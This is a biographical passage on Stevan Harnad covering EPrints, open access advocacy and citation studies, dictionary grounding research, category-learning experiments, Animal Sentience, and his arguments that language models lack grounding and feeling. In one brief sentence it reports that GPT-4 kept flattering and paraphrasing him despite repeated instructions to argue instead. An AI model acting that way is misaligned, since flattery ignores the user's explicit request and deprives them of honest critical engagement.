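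In October 1999 Ginsparg, Rick Luce and Herbert Van de Sompel brought archive builders together in Santa Fe to agree on a common format, so that readers could search all the archives at once instead of one at a time. Harnad promised to make CogPrints compatible and to turn it into free software that any university could install. Authors would no longer need an archive for their discipline, or one of their own, because their university could run one for all of them.

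Robert Tansley, another Southampton doctoral student, redesigned the software. He released the test version of EPrints on 29 September 2000 and warned that it was not ready for live use (Tansley, 2000). Christopher Gutteridge adapted it to the final standard a few months later and went on to develop version 2. Harnad (2001) credits all three programmers in his announcement of that upgrade. Harnad's own part was to conceive the project, lead the grant that supported it and recruit users. Tansley later left to create DSpace, a rival system, for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hewlett-Packard. By 2009 there were more than 250 EPrints installations worldwide.

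### Leaving the journal

Harnad resigned as editor of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2002. In its notice, Guettler's *BBS announcement*, Cambridge University Press expressed regret, thanked him for his energy and singled out his contribution to electronic publishing, but gave no reason for his resignation. Gavin Swanson, who managed the press's journals, ran the editorial side while the press looked for a successor.

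It found three: Barbara Finlay, Paul Bloom and Jeffrey Gray. They told readers that Harnad was stepping down to do research full-time. They also reported that an office move and staff changes had created a large backlog of papers over two years, and that with his help they had almost cleared it. They planned to cut the printed commentaries on each article from between 30 and 40 to about 20, and to make more room for discussion online.

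In his farewell to readers, Harnad was cheerful about the journal's future, though he admitted that the parting had caused some pain. He thought open peer commentary had arrived 25 years too early and would flourish online, where space and postage no longer limited it. He looked forward to finally writing commentaries himself.

### Green before gold

By then the campaign for free access had divided into two routes. In self-archiving, or green open access, authors publish in ordinary journals and post free copies of their papers online. In gold open access, the journal is free to read and often charges authors a fee. Harnad supported both routes in 1994, and the Budapest Open Access Initiative, which he helped to found, supported both in its 2002 declaration. From about 2003 he distanced himself from gold because he thought enthusiasm for it was distracting people from green.

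Harnad argued that researchers could post their own papers at once and at no extra cost, while subscriptions continued to pay for refereeing. They had to wait for publishers to provide gold open access, and publishers' income came from charging readers. In 2007 he estimated that about 10 per cent of journals were gold. Fees averaged about $1,000 an article, which universities could not easily afford while they were still paying for subscriptions to the other 90 per cent.

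Publishers objected that universal free copies would destroy subscriptions, and refereeing with them. Harnad replied that if libraries did cancel, the savings would pay for gold open access. Journals would by then only organise refereeing, so they would charge much less. He called this part of his argument speculation, and it had no precedent. He told Poynder that in the few subfields where nearly everyone already self-archived, there was no sign of cancellations. That ought to have reassured publishers, but it also meant that nobody had yet seen the savings needed to pay for gold.

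The harder problem was that most researchers did not post their papers, and only about 15 per cent of articles were available free. Harnad concluded that universities and funders would have to impose mandates, rules requiring their researchers to self-archive. Alma Swan's surveys encouraged him, with 81 per cent of researchers saying they would comply willingly and another 14 per cent reluctantly. Arthur Sale compared Australian universities and found that those with only an archive collected about 15 per cent of their yearly articles. Adding incentives raised this to about 30 per cent, and adding a mandate raised it above 50 per cent. Southampton's School of Electronics and Computer Science adopted the first departmental mandate, in 2002 or January 2003.

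Many journals allowed free copies only after an embargo, and Harnad designed a mandate to get round this. Authors had to deposit the final refereed draft as soon as a journal accepted it, but could keep it closed until the embargo ended. Until then, a reader could press a button that emailed the author, who could send a copy with one click. By his count, 62 per cent of journals already permitted immediate free access, so the button was needed for the other 38 per cent.

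The Dutch preferred persuasion. Their universities had built a national network of archives and offered authors help and publicity through schemes such as Cream of Science. Leo Waaijers, who managed the national programme, told Poynder, "Mandates cause resistance and they do not solve the problem." Harnad granted that the Netherlands had done better than almost any other country at filling its archives. But he objected, fairly, that the Dutch reported total deposits without saying how many were full texts of refereed articles or what share they made up of the country's 55,000 new articles a year. His own estimate of 30 per cent simply applied the Australian figure for incentives to the Netherlands, so he could not show that the Dutch would have done better with a mandate.

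### The dispute over citations

Harnad wanted to give authors a selfish reason to self-archive. A citation database company had compared 191 open access journals with other journals and found no difference in how often scientists cited the two groups. Harnad and Brody (2004), in *Comparing the Impact of Open Access (OA) vs. Non-OA Articles*, objected that no two journals are alike, and that the proper comparison is between free and subscription-only articles in the same journal. They reported an analysis that matched a large citation database against 260,000 papers on arXiv. Among physics articles from 1992 to 2001, the free ones had 2.5 to 5.8 times as many citations as the others.

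But authors had chosen which papers to post. If they tended to post their best work, or if the best-known physicists posted most, the free papers would have collected more citations anyway.

Davis, Lewenstein and colleagues (2008), in *Open access publishing, article downloads, and citations*, chose at random which articles to make free, rather than leaving the choice to authors. The American Physiological Society let them do this in 11 of its journals in early 2007, making the chosen articles free on publication. In the first six months, the 247 free articles had 89 per cent more full-text downloads and 42 per cent more PDF downloads than the 1,372 that remained behind a subscription. The free articles did not gain citations. After nine to twelve months, other papers had cited 59 per cent of them and 63 per cent of the rest. Allowing for other differences, the trial's margin of error ran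 from 19 per cent fewer citations for free articles to 10 per cent more. Davis and colleagues suggest that most of the extra readers do not write research papers, and that people who do already had access through their institutions or colleagues.

Harnad and his co-workers tested the same suspicion another way in *Self-Selected or Mandated, Open Access Increases Citation Impact for Higher Quality Research* (Gargouri, Hajjem and colleagues, 2010). They reasoned that if authors' choices explained the citation advantage, it should shrink where a mandate left authors less choice. They took 6,215 articles published between 2002 and 2006 from four institutions with early mandates: the Southampton school, the physics laboratory CERN, Queensland University of Technology and the University of Minho in Portugal. They compared these with 20,982 articles from the same journals and years, chosen for similar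 words in their titles. About 60 per cent of the mandating institutions' articles were free, against about 15 per cent of the others. The citation advantage was no smaller for mandated articles than for those that authors had posted by choice, and it remained after the team allowed for factors such as an article's age, length and number of authors.

Gargouri and colleagues concluded that free access causes the extra citations. Their design does not support so strong a conclusion, because authors at the four institutions still left out 40 per cent of their articles, and these may have been the weaker ones. The team acknowledges this possibility but considers it increasingly implausible. The randomised trial is better evidence about cause, but it covers only one field and one year. It also could not measure the effect of a permanent barrier, because the society opened all its articles after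 twelve months. Its results still make it hard to believe that free access alone multiplied citations several times over, as the physics ratios might suggest. The matter was still open a decade later, when *Citation advantage for open access articles in European Radiology* (2019) described the evidence as not yet unambiguous.

### The archivangelist

Harnad called himself an "archivangelist", and estimated in 2007 that he spent 14 to 16 hours a day at the keyboard, more than half of them on open access. Poynder reported that critics saw him as a bully and a fanatic who wore opponents down with rebuttals. Ginsparg, whose archive Harnad had taken as his model, used the word "bludgeon". Harnad admitted that he was sometimes combative and that this got in the way of his message. He denied that answering people point by point was bludgeoning, and said that his opponents seldom answered his points.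 He believed that parts of the movement had stopped inviting him to their meetings because of his criticisms, and he attended one meeting, Berlin 3, uninvited.

Harnad said he persisted because he had abandoned earlier ideas too easily, since they were complicated and he could never be sure of them. The case for self-archiving seemed to him so simple that it was almost a tautology. That may be true of the claim that a free paper can reach more readers than one behind a subscription, but not of his predictions about how authors would behave, which had been wrong in 1994.

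In his 2009 self-criticism, Harnad accepted much of the blame for the popularity of gold, because the original proposal had speculated about how publishers might recover their costs. He noted that people took to gold much more readily than to green, and that some even thought gold was the only kind of open access. Mandates were nevertheless spreading, with 68 at universities and departments and 42 at funders. He praised university leaders who had adopted them, including Bernard Rentier of Liège. The University of Liège gave Harnad an honorary doctorate in 2013, but his CV does not include the university's reasons.

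## Montreal: UQAM, McGill, Animal Sentience and language models, 2001–2026

Harnad ran much of the open access campaign from Montreal, where he held a Canada Research Chair at UQAM from 2001 to 2015 alongside his work at Southampton. He is a professor of psychology at UQAM and still listed it as his affiliation in December 2025. His position at McGill is less clear. McGill University's *Stevan Harnad* page, last updated in March 2012, lists him as a professor. Other biographical notes describe him as an adjunct professor, which fits better with a full-time chair elsewhere. *Stevan Harnad*, an undated profile from Montreal's Centre for Research on Brain, Language and Music (CRBLM), includes McGill among his institutions but gives no rank.

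At UQAM he and his students returned to two problems from his earlier work. His 1990 paper had left open how many words a person must learn from experience before they can learn the rest from definitions. He also wanted better evidence for an idea he had relied on, that learning a category changes how its members look.

### How many words need grounding

In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues took up the first question by treating a dictionary as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Harnad was the senior member of the team, and a journal published the paper in 2016. Each word in the graph is a point, and an arrow runs to it from every word in its definition. The graph leaves out words with a mainly grammatical job, such as "not" and "a". A toy dictionary of six words is enough to show the method.

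| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| big | not small |
| small | not big |
| animal | a beast |
| beast | a big animal |
| mouse | a small animal |
| rat | a big mouse |

No definition uses "rat", so removing it makes no other word harder to learn. After that, no remaining definition uses "mouse", so it can go too. The team calls the other four words the kernel. They define one another in two circles, "big" with "small" and "animal" with "beast", so a reader who knows none of them can't learn any of them from the dictionary. Knowing one word in each circle is enough to learn the rest. A reader who knows "small" and "beast", for example, can work out "big" and "animal", then "mouse", then "rat". A minimal grounding set, the smallest set from which all the dictionary's other words can be learned by definition alone, therefore has two words. There are four such sets, because either word in each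 circle will do.

"Big" and "small" depend on no word outside their own circle, and the team calls such words the core. "Beast" depends on "big", so the circle of "animal" and "beast" is a satellite of the core.

In a real dictionary the circles are long and tangled. Finding the smallest set of words that breaks all of them is a standard problem in graph theory, and no known method solves it quickly for every graph. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues used an optimisation program that added circles to the calculation as needed. It found exact answers for two learners' dictionaries, Cambridge and Longman. For the much larger Webster and WordNet, several days of computing produced sets that were almost as small as possible.

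| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Minimal grounding set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

The editors of the two learners' dictionaries had meant to define everything with about 2,000 common words. The team found that some definitions used other words and some words had no definition. In principle, less than a quarter as many words would have been enough to define everything.

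People use core words most often and learn them youngest, followed by satellite words and then the rest of the dictionary. Satellite words are the most concrete of the three groups. These differences are modest, and those in age of learning and concreteness shrink when the team allows for how often people use each word. Ratings of both are also missing for many rare words.

The study gives a number, which the 1990 paper did not, but only for a formal problem. The team used only the first meaning of each word and ignored word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would count as the same definition. The program also picked words because they break circles of definitions, whether or not anyone could learn them by pointing at things. At least half of each set it found came from the core, whose words are less concrete than those in the satellites. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues reply in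 part that "abstract" has two senses, since shape is an abstract property but people can see it. They also think it almost certainly false that anyone learns one minimal set from experience and everything else from definitions. People presumably keep mixing the two all their lives, but the team insists that the process must start with experience.

### Kalamites and Lakamites

The second question was whether learning to sort things changes how they look. For *Category learning can alter perception and its neural correlates* (2019), Pérez-Gay Juárez, Sicotte and colleagues taught people to sort black-and-white textures into two invented kinds, "Kalamites" and "Lakamites". The textures resembled visual static. Each consisted of hundreds of tiny square patterns, some of which appeared only in one kind, so there was no obvious stripe or spot to look for. People saw 400 textures over about 40 minutes,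 pressed K or L for each, and were told immediately whether they were right. Those who reached 80 per cent correct and stayed there counted as learners.

In the first experiment, 28 of 42 people learned the categories, and in the second, 24 of 41 did. People in the second experiment also rated how different 40 pairs of textures looked, on a scale from 1 to 9, before and after training. After training, the 18 people who learned gradually rated pairs from different categories 1.8 points further apart. They rated pairs from the same category 0.4 points closer together, but that change was too small to distinguish from chance. People who had the same training but failed to learn showed no reliable change of either kind.

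The learners might merely have acquired two names and rated textures as more different when their names differed, so the team recorded electrical activity from the scalp. An early response at the back of the head, about 150 to 220 milliseconds after a texture appeared, became smaller in learners. Researchers usually associate this response with seeing rather than deciding. Learners with a smaller early response after training also reported a greater separation between the categories. A later response, associated with memory and decisions, grew, but its size was unrelated to how different the textures looked.

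This is reasonable but not strong evidence that perception itself changed. The link between the early response and the ratings comes from only 18 people, and the difference in that response between learners and non-learners was borderline (p = 0.051). The team also could not control who learned. The eventual learners already saw the two kinds as somewhat different before training, which Pérez-Gay Juárez and colleagues attribute to looking at the pairs during the first round of ratings. Another possible explanation is that people who are better at telling these textures apart learn them more easily. The team's neural network, trained first on examples without feedback and then with correction, produced the same separation between categories.

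*Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity*, a later experiment on diagnosing skin lesions, also supports the view that learning categories changes how things look. It attributes the change to the demands of the task and the categories in the world rather than to the labels in people's heads. This fits Harnad's theory, in which the feature filter comes first and the name is attached to it afterwards.

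### The Hungarian Academy of Sciences

The Hungarian Academy of Sciences elected Harnad an external member in 2001. Ten years later he used the position to defend Hungarian philosophers who had criticised the governing party, Fidesz, and its prime minister, Viktor Orbán. Parts of the press were attacking the philosophers, and the police were investigating their research grants. Harnad wrote an open letter to the academy's president, József Pálinkás, and more than 60 external members signed it. On 8 October 2016 he resigned from the academy in protest at what he saw as Orbán's dismantling of liberal democracy. A Nobel prizewinner had joined the protest by 20 October.

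### Animal Sentience

Harnad returned to journal editing with *Animal Sentience*, which the Humane Society of the United States launched in 2015 through its Institute for Science and Policy. The first articles appeared in 2016. WellBeing International, an animal-welfare organisation, now publishes the journal, and Harnad is its editor-in-chief. Like *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, it uses open peer commentary, but it is free to read online and accepts both invited and uninvited commentaries.

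The neuroscientist Brian Key started the first big argument with *Why Fish Do Not Feel Pain* (2016). He argued that pain in people depends on particular circuits in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and that fish lack these circuits, so a hooked fish struggles without feeling anything. Dozens of commentators responded, and most disagreed. Some objected that a different structure might do the same job in fish, since birds can do much of what mammals do without a cortex like ours. Others pointed to behaviour that looks like more than a reflex. The biologist Lynne Sneddon had found that trout stopped feeding for hours after an irritant was injected into their lips, and that painkillers reduced such effects. Key's argument assumes that only a cortex-like circuit can produce feeling, which evidence from humans alone cannot establish. The behaviour does not settle the question either, since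 Key could accept all of it and still deny that the trout felt anything.

In the journal's opening editorial, *Animal Sentience: The Other-Minds Problem* (2016), Harnad argued that although nobody can observe another creature's feelings, people readily infer them in babies, who cannot talk. He saw no reason to limit this inference to humans, and it matters morally because a creature that can feel can be hurt. Elsewhere he distinguished necessity from luxury, and argued that people who can live in good health without eating animals have no excuse for making animals suffer. He is a vegan, and said publicly in 2013 that he was ashamed of having been a vegetarian for fifty years.

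The argument holds even if it is uncertain whether fish feel pain. If they do, ignoring it causes enormous harm, whereas wrongly assuming that they do mostly means a change of diet. The argument is harder to apply to simpler animals, for which the evidence of feeling is weaker and the numbers are far larger.

### A conversation with GPT-4

Harnad aimed his 1990 argument at programs whose rules people had written by hand. Large language models, which learn to predict the next word from vast amounts of text, gave him a much harder case. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) published a long conversation he had with one of them, OpenAI's GPT-4, while preparing a talk for Mila, the Montreal research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. The journal version appeared in February 2025.

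Harnad wanted GPT-4 to argue with him and repeatedly told it to stop flattering him, but it mostly paraphrased and praised his points. The ideas in the paper are therefore his, and the conversation hardly tests them. He cut much of the praise before publication.

Harnad concluded that GPT-4 does not understand anything, but he admitted that its abilities astonished him and thought that nobody could yet explain them.

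The first half of his argument uses the zebra example in a new way. The girl who learns "zebra" must already have grounded "horse" and "stripes", but her teacher need not have. A dictionary can teach her the word without understanding it, and so can a language model. In *Language writ large* Harnad concludes that GPT-4 can ground new words for its readers but has no grounding of its own, either from experience or from definitions. More text would not give it any, since that would only make the dictionary bigger.

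In the second half, Harnad offers what he calls "hunches" about why the model does so well anyway. People with bodies wrote the text, and they rarely say things that make no sense to them, so the pattern of what they do and do not say may reflect the world, even though no single word resembles what it stands for. This pattern might be visible only in more text than any person could read. He also suggests that neural networks may separate verbal categories internally, much as his 1991 networks did with simple stimuli. A third hunch comes from Chomsky, who once proposed that some sentences never occur because nobody can think them. If so, human text would reflect the limits of human thought, and a model trained on it would learn them.

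Harnad offers no test for any of these hunches, and in the first he may concede more than he intends. If the structure of text mirrors the structure of the world, a model that learns the structure of text has learned something about the world. Harnad would answer that the resemblance means something only to a person who can compare the text with the world.

### Cameras, arms and the order of learning

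Harnad thinks the obvious remedy, giving the model a camera and a robot arm, gets the order of learning wrong. In his view, a system must first learn categories one by one, by acting on things and finding out whether it acted correctly, and only then acquire most of its words. Attaching a camera to a model that already has all the words would, he thinks, produce at best a "toy" that could deal with a few objects. He asks what would happen inside such a hybrid if its text already described a cat as a small felid but its senses had never picked one out, and whether the language part would then train the sensory part or the reverse.

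According to Harnad, Bengio disagreed with him at the talk, saying that the models have "another kind" of understanding and that engineers were already extending the same methods to input from sensors and would eventually extend them to movement. The paper gives only Harnad's account of this exchange.

His objection is weaker than the rest of his case. T3, the robotic Turing Test, tests only what a candidate can do, regardless of the order in which it learned. A robot that began with text and ended up able to handle everything it talks about would pass. Harnad may be right that nobody can build such a robot, but that is a prediction about engineering, and the symbol grounding problem does not imply it. He also cites Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf but learned language through touch and movement. Her case supports him against people who think grounding requires sight or hearing, but it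 leaves open how little contact with the world might be enough.

### "Cheating" and the replies

In December 2025, Harnad argued in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* that language models pass T2, the conversational test, by "cheating", because they have "a superhuman database of crib notes" that grounded people wrote. He thinks Turing did not foresee this and would have dismissed it.

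The accusation makes sense because Harnad wants the test to help explain how people think and talk, and a system that needs almost everything ever written is a poor explanation of how a child learns to talk from a few years of conversation. But we can infer little from it about what the system can do. A student with crib notes can still hand in correct answers, and Harnad's theory sets no limit on how good a model's answers can become. He predicts one inability for a model that has only text, which is that it cannot recognise or handle the things it describes. It is also odd that he now says models pass T2, because earlier the same year he had insisted that the test lasts a lifetime, and no model has been tested for that long.

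Harnad was replying to Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé, who had just published a mathematical analysis of the symbol grounding problem. Their analysis represents people as reaching true statements through experience of the world, and language models as reaching them through content that people have already produced. They conclude that models circumvent the problem rather than solve it. Harnad agrees that models have no grounding, but he objects that an arrow labelled "experience" leaves out what matters most, the ability to do things with the objects that words name. Otherwise they disagree mainly about whether to call what models do circumvention or fraud.

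Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière disagree with Harnad more deeply. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), they separate five things that people call grounding and argue that only one matters here: whether a system's internal states are about things in the world. They borrow a philosophical theory on which a state is about something if it carries information about that thing and exists because carrying this information was useful. On this view, a frog's brain state is about flies because tracking flies kept the frog's ancestors alive. Developers train language models further on human judgements of their answers, and people often favour answers that get the facts right. This training can therefore select internal states because they track the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a model can refer to the world without a body, and that adding a body or a camera would not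 be enough by itself.

Harnad would say that the facts reach the model only through the people who judge its answers. That is true, but people also learn most of what they know about distant galaxies and dead kings from other people. His answer is that they started with words they had grounded for themselves. The disagreement is therefore about whether a system must be able to pick out some things unaided before any of its words can refer. Harnad has always held that it must, because dictionary definitions lead only to more words. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that the right history of selection can make words refer without this ability. Their reply is similar to Fodor's, but unlike him they specify what connects a symbol to the world.

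### Grounding without feeling

Harnad published a conversation about consciousness with Claude, Anthropic's language model, on the same web page as the December post. In it he again distinguishes grounding from feeling, and he objects to the word "experience" because it blurs the distinction. In his view, even a robot that passed T3 and whose internal workings also matched a human brain would not explain why anyone feels anything.

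Harnad told Claude flatly that it does not feel, although by his own account nobody can observe feelings in others, and he asks people to give fish the benefit of the doubt. There are good reasons to treat fish and language models differently. Fish share ancestors and much of their nervous system with people, and a trout that stops eating did not learn to do so from human descriptions of pain. A model's sentences about feelings come from people who had them, so they are poor evidence that the model has any. But that is not evidence that the model feels nothing, and Harnad has no test that would justify his certainty.
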